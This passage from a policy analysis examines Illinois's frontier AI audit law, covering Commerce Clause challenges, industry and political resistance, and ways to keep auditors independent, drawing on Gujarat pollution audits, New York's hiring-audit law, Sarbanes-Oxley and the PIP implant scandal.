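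The third argument comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court held that a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack his cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at his plant just across the California border. He would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000 so that the boxes could carry the state's name. In *Ross*, three justices in the majority doubted that judges can weigh such different burdens and benefits against each other, but the other six justices kept the test, which is still hard for challengers to meet.

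### One audit for fifty states, and three that conflict

Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires one auditor to comply with the Illinois law. If every other state passes the same law and accepts the same report, one audit will serve all fifty. It might cost $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at moderate assurance. That is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The auditor works in California and reads records of tests done there, but after *Ross* this effect outside Illinois should not be enough to invalidate the law, so the developer would almost certainly lose if it challenged the law in court.

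If every state required its own auditor, fifty audits at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 10% of revenue for a developer just above the threshold. Fifty teams would also have access to the developer's secrets, and the public would learn almost nothing from the fiftieth audit that it had not learned from the first. The developer would then have a serious argument under *Pike*, although each state would respond that its own audit cost only $1 million and that it was not responsible for the other 49. A state can avoid this dispute by accepting an equivalent audit done for another state.

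Duplication is expensive, but a company can live with it. Conflicting rules can be worse, as the demands of three imaginary states show.

| Subject | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The same firm for three years | A new firm every year | Any qualified firm |
| Auditor's copies of test records | Keep them for five years | Destroy them after the report | No rule |
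| A safeguard failure not yet repaired | Publish it within 30 days | Keep it secret until repaired | Report it to the state only |

The developer can solve the first two conflicts legally, though it pays twice, by hiring separate auditors for States A and B, either of whom could also serve State C. In the third conflict, the developer cannot publish the failure for State A and keep it secret for State B, because a website is visible everywhere.

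Illinois lost a case much like this in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959). Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving between the two states would have had to stop and change its mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule, partly because the curved design had no proven safety advantage. A court here would probably strike down whichever publication rule had the weaker justification and leave the rest of both audit laws in force. State B could argue that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. State A would have to show why the public needed to know within 30 days. State A might also reply that *Bibb* does not apply to websites because, as the Court suggested in *Ross*, it belongs to a small group of cases about trucks and trains.

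No such conflict exists yet, because Illinois is the only state that requires these audits. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of AI law and is weak evidence of the burden of safety audits. Schruers gave a better example of conflict on the December panel, citing online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so.

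Congress could also settle the commerce question in the states' favor. In *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that discriminated against out-of-state insurers, because Congress had consented to such taxes. If the final version of Trahan's floor clearly authorized states to require stricter audits, it would protect the Illinois law from most Commerce Clause challenges as well as from preemption. The authorization would have to be explicit, because courts do not infer it from a clause that merely leaves state laws alone.

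## Political pressure and industry resistance

Even if Congress leaves states free to require audits, a requirement lasts only if elected officials keep it in force and fund its enforcement. Opponents can get the audit clause removed while the bill is still a draft, or persuade the governor to veto the bill. Some governors sign a bill only after legislators promise to amend it, so the clause can still be removed after the signing. Once the law is enacted, legislators can delay its start, repeal it, or leave it unfunded.

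Withholding money attracts the least attention. A federal statute lets people who have lost the right to own a gun ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to restore it. In 1992 Congress began forbidding the bureau to spend money on applications from individuals, so for decades the bureau could not act on them, although the statute never changed. Illinois has partly guarded against this by having developers' fees cover the cost of administering its Act, but the attorney general still needs lawyers to enforce it.

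### What happened to five measures

| Measure | What supporters lost | Who removed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | The whole bill, including an annual audit | Governor Gavin Newsom, by veto | September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act | The audit clause | Negotiators | Before the final text |
| Utah HB 286 | The whole bill, which had no reported audit clause | The bill died in the state Senate after a White House letter | Early 2026 |
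| Colorado AI Act | Five months, then many testing and safety duties | The legislature and Governor Jared Polis | August 2025 and May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | One year, for the framework and audit duties | The legislature | May 2026 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year from 2026, in wording close to the clause Illinois later adopted, and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, so his veto does not show that he opposed audits. The next bill, SB 53, is better evidence that an audit clause was hard to pass in California. One version required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the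 requirement in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed the bill.

New York dropped its audit clause with less publicity. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the state initially passed an audit requirement that was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. It does not say who asked for the change. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* reports instead that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Law firms that compared the three state laws found an audit duty only in Illinois, so NPR Illinois was probably describing an older version of New York's act.

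Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill then died in the Senate, though Fiefia says he withdrew it. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he still plans to bring the bill back. Keith reported that Fiefia told a December 1 panel on federal preemption that Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits mandatory.

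Colorado was already reconsidering its AI act before xAI sued, which makes the act a weak example of a lawsuit frightening a state into retreat, though it is the one usually cited. At a special session in August 2025, legislators moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On March 17, a working group convened by Governor Polis published a proposed rewrite. xAI did not sue until April 9, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The company claimed that the act compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department also sued, and Polis signed the replacement on May 14.

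The suits may have hurried legislators or helped those who wanted a weaker law, but the governor's group was at work before xAI sued. The earlier delay also mattered, because the original duties had never taken effect and legislators could drop them without removing a protection that anyone had used.

Illinois legislators moved much faster. They announced the bill as part of a package on May 13, the Senate passed it on May 21, and the House passed it six days later. The five senators who voted against it were all Republicans. Schweikert reports that amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that wanted the law. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Anthropic therefore had some influence over the terms of its own audits.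 That is common in lawmaking, and clearer qualifications help everyone, but the confidentiality rules also let a developer forbid its auditor to take notes.

Support from Anthropic and OpenAI probably explains much of the difference between Illinois and New York. Opponents in Illinois could not say that an audit requirement was unworkable for frontier developers when two of the most prominent had asked legislators to pass it.

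### Why would a developer ask for an audit?

A company might support audits because it thinks they make AI safer, because it wants one national rule, or because they would burden its rivals. Each motive should lead the company to behave differently.

A developer that cared mainly about safety should be willing to accept outside scrutiny before its competitors do. Anthropic has some claim to this, since it promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators unilaterally. It has also paid to help elect people who favor regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, a group that backs such candidates. But a reputation for safety also attracts customers, so this conduct does not prove that Anthropic is motivated only by safety.

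OpenAI's record fits this explanation less well. The company opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 315, although both bills included an audit requirement. The comparison is imperfect because SB 1047 also included heavier duties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally helped fund the main political group opposing Public First.

OpenAI has said openly that it wants one rule. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". On the day the House passed SB 315, the company published a governance framework designed to match the three states' laws, according to Crowell & Moring. But the Illinois law differs from the other two in requiring the audit, so a company that wanted only uniformity should have asked Illinois to delete that requirement. Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of AI startups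 called the American Innovators Network, complained that the audit made the bill depart from the common standard.

OpenAI may have expected Congress to copy Illinois, or may have been willing to accept audits in exchange for a federal law that displaced the state ones. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published days later on June 4, proposed such a trade. It combined audits every six months with a freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, and both would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Leading the Future, a group that Brockman helps fund, supported the draft's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, but that support is not evidence that the industry accepts audits. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)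 shows that the group announced it before his June 2 primary, and so before he published the draft.

In Illinois, the weakest explanation for why large companies want audits is that they hope to crush small ones. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to pay for an audit unless a richer affiliate brings it over the threshold. The explanation is slightly more plausible for the FRONTIER Act, because its lower tier could cover a heavily funded startup with modest revenue. But the startup would fall under the bill only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so a $1 million audit would cost at most a thousandth of that spending.

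Concern for safety explains Anthropic's conduct fairly well, and the wish for a uniform rule explains OpenAI's better than other motives do. Legislators should not treat the two kinds of support as equally reliable, because a company that backs audits to get a uniform rule may stop if Congress offers one without audits.

### What the trade groups object to

The complaint that audits lack standards is a strong objection to audits that judge whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to audits that check whether a developer kept its promises. The trade groups also have objections that good standards would not resolve.

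In CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Megan Stokes of CCIA worries that an audit could become a "security blanket" because people would see a seal of approval without knowing what the auditor had examined. Such misplaced confidence might lead legislators to decide that they had dealt with the problem and pass nothing stronger. After an accident, a developer could also point to several years of clean reports on a framework that required little.

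Supporters of the law partly concede the point. Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told NPR Illinois that a developer could pass its audit and still release something risky. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, responds to Stokes that companies currently write their own plans and decide whether those plans are good enough. That is true but does not answer her objection, because the Illinois auditor does not decide whether a plan is good enough. A better answer is that auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, while a developer's own assurance comes with no such description. The objection is a good reason to demand more of auditors and to stop companies from advertising a clean report as proof of safety, but not to drop the audit.

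Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Kudon called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. This is wrong for nearly all startups under SB 315, but it makes more sense as a prediction. Other states may copy the audit with a lower threshold, and startups cannot easily tell which ones will. Legislators in other states can reduce that risk by using the same threshold as Illinois and accepting the same report.

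Stokes also asks how auditors would protect whistleblowers. An auditor's finding about a skipped test may make it easy to identify the engineer who reported it. A legislature can deal with this by extending its whistleblower protections to anyone who speaks to an auditor, and should do so before the first audits.

The Trump administration argues more broadly that rules on AI would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, replies that California's law has been in force since January and that leading AI companies are still there. Her reply is fair but limited, because the law is less than a year old and does not require an audit. An audit costing a few million dollars a year is unlikely to decide a race between companies that spend billions, but a rule that delayed every release until an auditor had finished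 could affect the outcome.

### Pledges and the White House Accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and the Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see more than an annual auditor, being present while staff were still running tests and arguing about the results, but this access would depend on a voluntary promise that the company could withdraw.

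The second offer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for companies to set up internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, use independent external auditors, and have a board committee oversee the reports from both. CBS News describes it as voluntary and nonbinding, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no penalty.

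These promises could make a legal duty easier to impose. In 2024 leading developers pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the next year California made much the same promise a legal requirement. Companies that have hired an outside auditor under the Accord will also find it harder to argue in 2028 that no competent auditor exists, because they will have written contracts, agreed on security rules and trained people who can do the work.

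Voluntary checks have displaced legislation before. In 1999 the FTC advised Congress against an online privacy law for the time being, partly because websites were signing up for privacy seals. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive privacy law. TRUSTe, one of the main seal companies, promised to recheck its clients every year, but in 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of those checks.

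The administration's other voluntary scheme shows how easily such arrangements can be weakened. An early draft of Trump's June executive order asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, but the version he signed asked for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). By September the government had a framework for these reviews but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping their commitments. Advocates objected to the secrecy in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

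So far, the September pledges have not made the sponsors of audit bills give up. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says her revised FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give independent evaluators embedded access. This would make the companies' own offer mandatory. The Accord is more likely to hinder her bill than help it, because the President, who would have to sign the bill, can cite the Accord as evidence that the industry already has auditors.

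### Campaign money and the November elections

Politicians who support state AI laws often cite a Senate vote of July 1, 2025. The House had passed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates senators' support for state regulation. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. The White House then tried to put a ban into a defense bill and, when that failed too, turned to the executive order against state AI laws. The Senate vote shows that a ban without federal rules to replace the state laws was unpopular in 2025, but not how many senators would vote to require audits.

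The industry then spent heavily on elections, though it was divided. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the totals for the two main groups:

| Group | Position | Spending in the midterms | Candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter rules | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

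Leading the Future's better record is partly due to its choice of candidates, many of whom had safe seats and little history on AI. Its most important victory was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Legislators elsewhere might conclude that sponsoring a frontier AI law invites well-funded opposition.

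But the victory cost the group a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees protested. In November, Public First helped elect to Congress two other lawmakers who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

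Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and raised their number of governorships to 30, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. This was not a vote for safety audits, however, because the local ballot measures were about data centers, and a person who objects to one near her home may have no opinion on who checks a biological test. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both AI groups largely stayed out of the general election after fighting over the primaries. The results make it safer for politicians to support audits, but they do not supply the votes to pass an audit law.

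New proposals came quickly. Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and it would let the government order a developer to correct specific failings. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before release and safety standards written by NIST. An audit before release would be far more demanding than the Illinois audit, because a late or critical report could delay a product. Pritzker asked Congress to require risk assessment and testing without overriding state laws.

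The National Governors Association, whose AI council has two Democratic and two Republican members, also published principles in November. According to a post reproduced in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), the council calls for independent evaluations or audits of frontier models. In the division of work the post describes, Washington would handle national risks from developing advanced AI, and states would protect workers, consumers and children. Governors who accept that division might let Congress replace the Illinois audit with a good federal one.

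None of this has become law. Obernolte said on November 22 that Congress could still pass an AI package before the end of the year, since major parts of it were ready for the House floor. The parts known to have cleared committee by September did not include the audit. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the audit was in the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. At the December 1 panel, however, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

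Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans to pass an audit bill. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The 60-vote rule also protects Illinois's audit law, since Republicans cannot pass a ban on state audits without many Democratic votes.

For the next year, the audit duty is more vulnerable to the Illinois legislature than to the federal government. The General Assembly will meet in 2027 before any developer has had to hire an auditor, just as Colorado's legislature met before its act had taken effect. Outright repeal is unlikely after a vote of 110 to 0. A second postponement would be easier to defend, particularly if developers reported that they could not find qualified auditors, and it would spare legislators a vote against audits.

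## Independence of the auditor

Even if the General Assembly keeps the audit duty, a developer could comply by hiring an auditor that never finds any problems. The Illinois Act requires an "independent audit", but an auditor that owns no shares in a developer may still lose its largest account if it criticizes that developer. Independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays it, who can dismiss it, what else it sells to the client, and who checks its work. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly does not fully secure independence in any of these respects.

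| Part of independence | What SB 315 provides | Secured? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer chooses, and no official approves the choice | No |
| Payment | The developer pays, but may not tie the fee to the result | In part |
| Dismissal | No rule | No |
| Other services | Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, but no clause mentions consulting | Unclear |
| Checks on the auditor | The auditor must describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest, but nobody reviews its work | No |

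The rule on fees stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. If an annual audit costs $1 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years, a critical first report puts $4 million in future fees at risk, even though nothing in the contract depends on the result.

A developer could also end the contract mid-audit because the auditor asked too many questions, without having to tell anyone why. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the previous auditor. Illinois could copy that rule at almost no cost.

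Keith reported that Utah lawmakers are also looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors, preferably without expanding government.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions in three seasons and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator.

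On paper, this system had more safeguards than the one in Illinois. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

Nobody involved in the pollution audits studied in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) trusted the audit reports. The paper found that plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. The low price suggests that many auditors skipped some of the samples and made up the numbers.

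The researchers and the regulator tested a different system for two years. They included all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also began paying for accuracy. Auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

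Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The colleges found that about 56% of readings met the pollution standards, but the auditors had reported that nearly 85% did. The pattern was clearest for soot and dust from boilers, where auditors put 73% of plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, just under the legal limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. An auditor who invents a reading just under the limit makes the plant look compliant without reporting a suspiciously low number.

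The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, from roughly 29 of every 100 readings to five. But its auditors still reported far more plants just below the limit for soot and dust than the colleges found.

The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings normally vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings that met the standards barely rose.

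The regulator's penalties probably explain why, because a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. The regulator sent a closure warning or ordered a plant's utilities disconnected in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They acknowledge that they cannot say how much each change contributed because they tested the changes as a package, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began. They also acknowledge that two years may be too short to show whether auditors would eventually learn to collude with the people checking them.

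### What the experiment implies for AI

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. The new system therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. This is a warning for Illinois, because even a safety researcher with an excellent reputation would face the same pressure if the developer could replace him.

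The experiment also shows that honest reports change a company's behavior only if an unfavorable report has consequences for the company. A truthful audit of a developer's biological testing would achieve little if the attorney general ignored it and customers never read it.

The method of checking is harder to transfer. Two chemists who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a skipped novice trial was a "material" deviation. Still, much of a compliance audit consists of checking facts that a second auditor could verify: whether the trial took place, which model the company tested, and whether the published summary matches the raw results.

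Gujarat also had a much larger audit market, with 42 firms at work in the experiment's first year and hundreds of plants to assign them to, while the Illinois duty probably covers about five developers. An AI auditor needs time to learn how a company trains and releases its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a regulator might assign auditors for longer than a year in complex fields.

AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than auditors of textile plants in Surat, because a scandal at a leading AI developer would make international news. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can restrain auditors in a market with few firms, but note that it has not been enough in the United States without official oversight.

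### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 failed in a different way, because most employers never published an audit for anyone to judge. Shortly after the law took effect in July 2023, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find public results from only five companies. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one, although more than 98% use software to track job applicants, and the law may not cover all of that software.

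The main cause is the loophole that lets each employer decide whether its software is covered. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the city interprets this to mean that the tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrides the others. An employer whose recruiters read the top-ranked applications can argue that their judgment mattered more than the ranking.

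This makes even the published results hard to interpret. Under a common rule of thumb, a hiring tool is suspect if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 comparisons in the audits collected for *Null Compliance* passed this test. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

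Weak supervision made the loophole worse. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller criticized the city's handling of complaints and found its compliance checks inaccurate. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's reviewers found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

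Illinois has largely avoided this loophole by using computing power and revenue to define which companies it covers. A developer with $2 billion in revenue cannot escape an audit by claiming that its employees make the important decisions. But Illinois could repeat New York's supervisory failure, because no official has to check the quality of the audits.

### Financial audits before and after Enron

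American financial auditing had bad incentives and weak supervision before 2002. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts would have put both payments at risk. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The large accounting firms reviewed one another's work at the time, and Deloitte had just given Andersen a favorable review.

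Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It took the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from a company's managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. It also created the PCAOB, the oversight board whose structure the Supreme Court later corrected. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and is funded mainly by fees on listed companies.

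Its inspectors still find many poor audits. In 2023 they concluded that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure fell to 39% overall, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest American firms. These figures do not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, and they probably overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors choose many risky audits to review. Nobody collected comparable figures before 2002, so these figures cannot show how much the law improved audits.

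Better evidence comes from countries that did not let the board inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies and found that those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The prospect of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news, even though the client still pays them.

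Inspections work less well if auditors know which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and used the lists to improve some of the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An official who checks AI audits should keep secret which ones will be checked, including from anyone who might soon work for an auditor.

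### The certifier and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. European law required an outside body to certify the company's quality controls, and PIP chose and paid a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, to do this. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, while TÜV Rheinland's certification was still in force.

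TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's employees used the warnings to hide the industrial silicone. In those years the certifier never examined the implants or the company's business records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

The failure was mainly due to weak supervision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, although they had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. PIP's control over the contract may have discouraged TÜV Rheinland from asking awkward questions, but there is little evidence that TÜV Rheinland knowingly protected PIP. A Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. European rules now require certifiers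 of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

An AI auditor can avoid this mistake by looking for records that a dishonest developer would find hard to fake. A company that claims to have run a trial with 100 novices must have recruited and paid them. If it made no payments, the trial probably did not take place, however convincing the written protocol is. The Illinois Act gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include payment records if the auditor requests them.

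### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: a new auditor every few years | An auditor that grows too close to its client | The developer chooses each new auditor | Every new firm has to learn the company and see its secrets |
| Assignment by the state | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and dismissing a strict one | Careless work | Officials may choose badly or for political reasons |
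| Payment from a common fund | The developer's control over the fee | Shopping, if the developer still chooses | Someone has to set the right fee |
| Re-audit of a random sample | False or careless findings that a second team can check | A developer's preference for lenient firms | A second team needs money and access |

Rotation is the weakest of the four options. Gujarat already limited each firm to three years at a plant, and its audits were still false, because a firm with a reputation for leniency could expect other plants to hire it. Rotation is also unpopular with companies. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, but lets the same firm stay indefinitely. In 2013, when the PCAOB was considering requiring companies to change firms, the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid it. The Senate never passed the bill, but the board dropped the idea.

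Having the state assign auditors addresses the cause more directly, because the developer can neither choose a lenient auditor nor replace a strict one. Under a reform South Korea passed in 2017, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years and must then accept one named by the regulator for three. The company still pays the auditor, so assignment does not require a common fund. In Illinois, assignment would make the audit look more like a government search, so the legislature would have to let a developer contest a demand for files before facing a penalty.

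A common fund would be easy to set up. Developers in Illinois already pay a share of the state's cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could add the auditors' fees to that bill. Five audits at $1 million each would cost $5 million a year. The fund would do little by itself if developers still chose their auditors, because they could pick lenient ones. If the state set the fee too low, auditors would be tempted to skip work, as they did in Gujarat.

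There are so few developers that a random sample for re-auditing might be a single audit each year. If the state picked one of five audits each year, a particular developer would have about a one-in-three chance of going unchecked for five years. The state could instead re-check part of every audit, such as a random fifth of the promises in each developer's framework. Either way, the developer would have to preserve its test records and the model version the auditor examined. A second auditor would also need to see the first one's notes, which the developer may currently forbid the auditor to take.

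Brundage and colleagues recommend a permanent body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for favorable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms. Waiting periods would matter because an auditor's best job offer may come from the company being audited, but they would also make it harder to recruit auditors with recent experience at a developer.

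If Illinois makes only one change, it should be random re-audits, with a power to bar auditors who file false or careless reports. Developers could still choose their own auditors, and the American experience with inspections suggests that they help even under that arrangement. Duflo and colleagues warn, however, that checks alone give weak incentives as long as leniency helps an auditor win business. If the re-audits show that developers are choosing lenient firms, the next step should therefore be to assign auditors to them.

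### Whether assigned auditors would be competent

Developers can object that an official would not know which firms are competent. An assigned auditor might misread a test log, demand irrelevant files, fail to notice that the company had tested the wrong version of a model, or handle dangerous biological information carelessly. A developer knows its own systems and has good reason to avoid an incompetent auditor.

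A developer benefits from an auditor that misses things, so if it chooses its own, it may pick a firm that is competent enough to look credible but unlikely to press hard. In the Gujarat study, the researchers assigned auditors only from firms that the regulator had already certified. Those firms could take accurate readings, and did so more often when the plant was not their customer.

Illinois could do the same by assigning auditors from a list of firms with the "demonstrated competence" the Act already requires. A developer could reject a firm for a specific reason, such as weak computer security or work for a competitor, and an official would decide whether the reason was good. The state could keep an auditor in place for three years so that the auditor had time to learn about the company. If no single firm had all the necessary skills, the lead auditor could bring in biologists or security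 specialists, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

The objection still has some force, because auditing a frontier developer, unlike sampling wastewater, is not routine work. A list of qualified firms also helps only if several firms qualify. With two or three, the state would have little to choose from, and a developer that rejected one could nearly choose its own auditor again. Illinois could start with random re-audits and wait to assign auditors until more firms have done these audits.

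## Few developers, few auditors and weak penalties

The shortage of qualified firms also makes a careless auditor hard to punish, because a developer that loses its auditor may not find another. Developers are hard to punish too, because there are only a few of them, they are rich, and governments rely on their models.

A penalty deters a company if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the law. The economist Gary Becker popularized this rule in 1968. If parking illegally saves a driver $10 and the fine is $50, the fine deters him once the chance of a ticket is above one in five. The rule leaves out conscience and reputation, so it measures only the deterrent effect of the penalty itself.

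### What $3 million can deter

In May 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate it would earn $3 million, the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation, in 34 minutes. The European Union could fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $1.4 billion, which is 11 days' revenue. The actual EU maximum would be somewhat lower, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover and the $47 billion figure projects recent sales over a full year.

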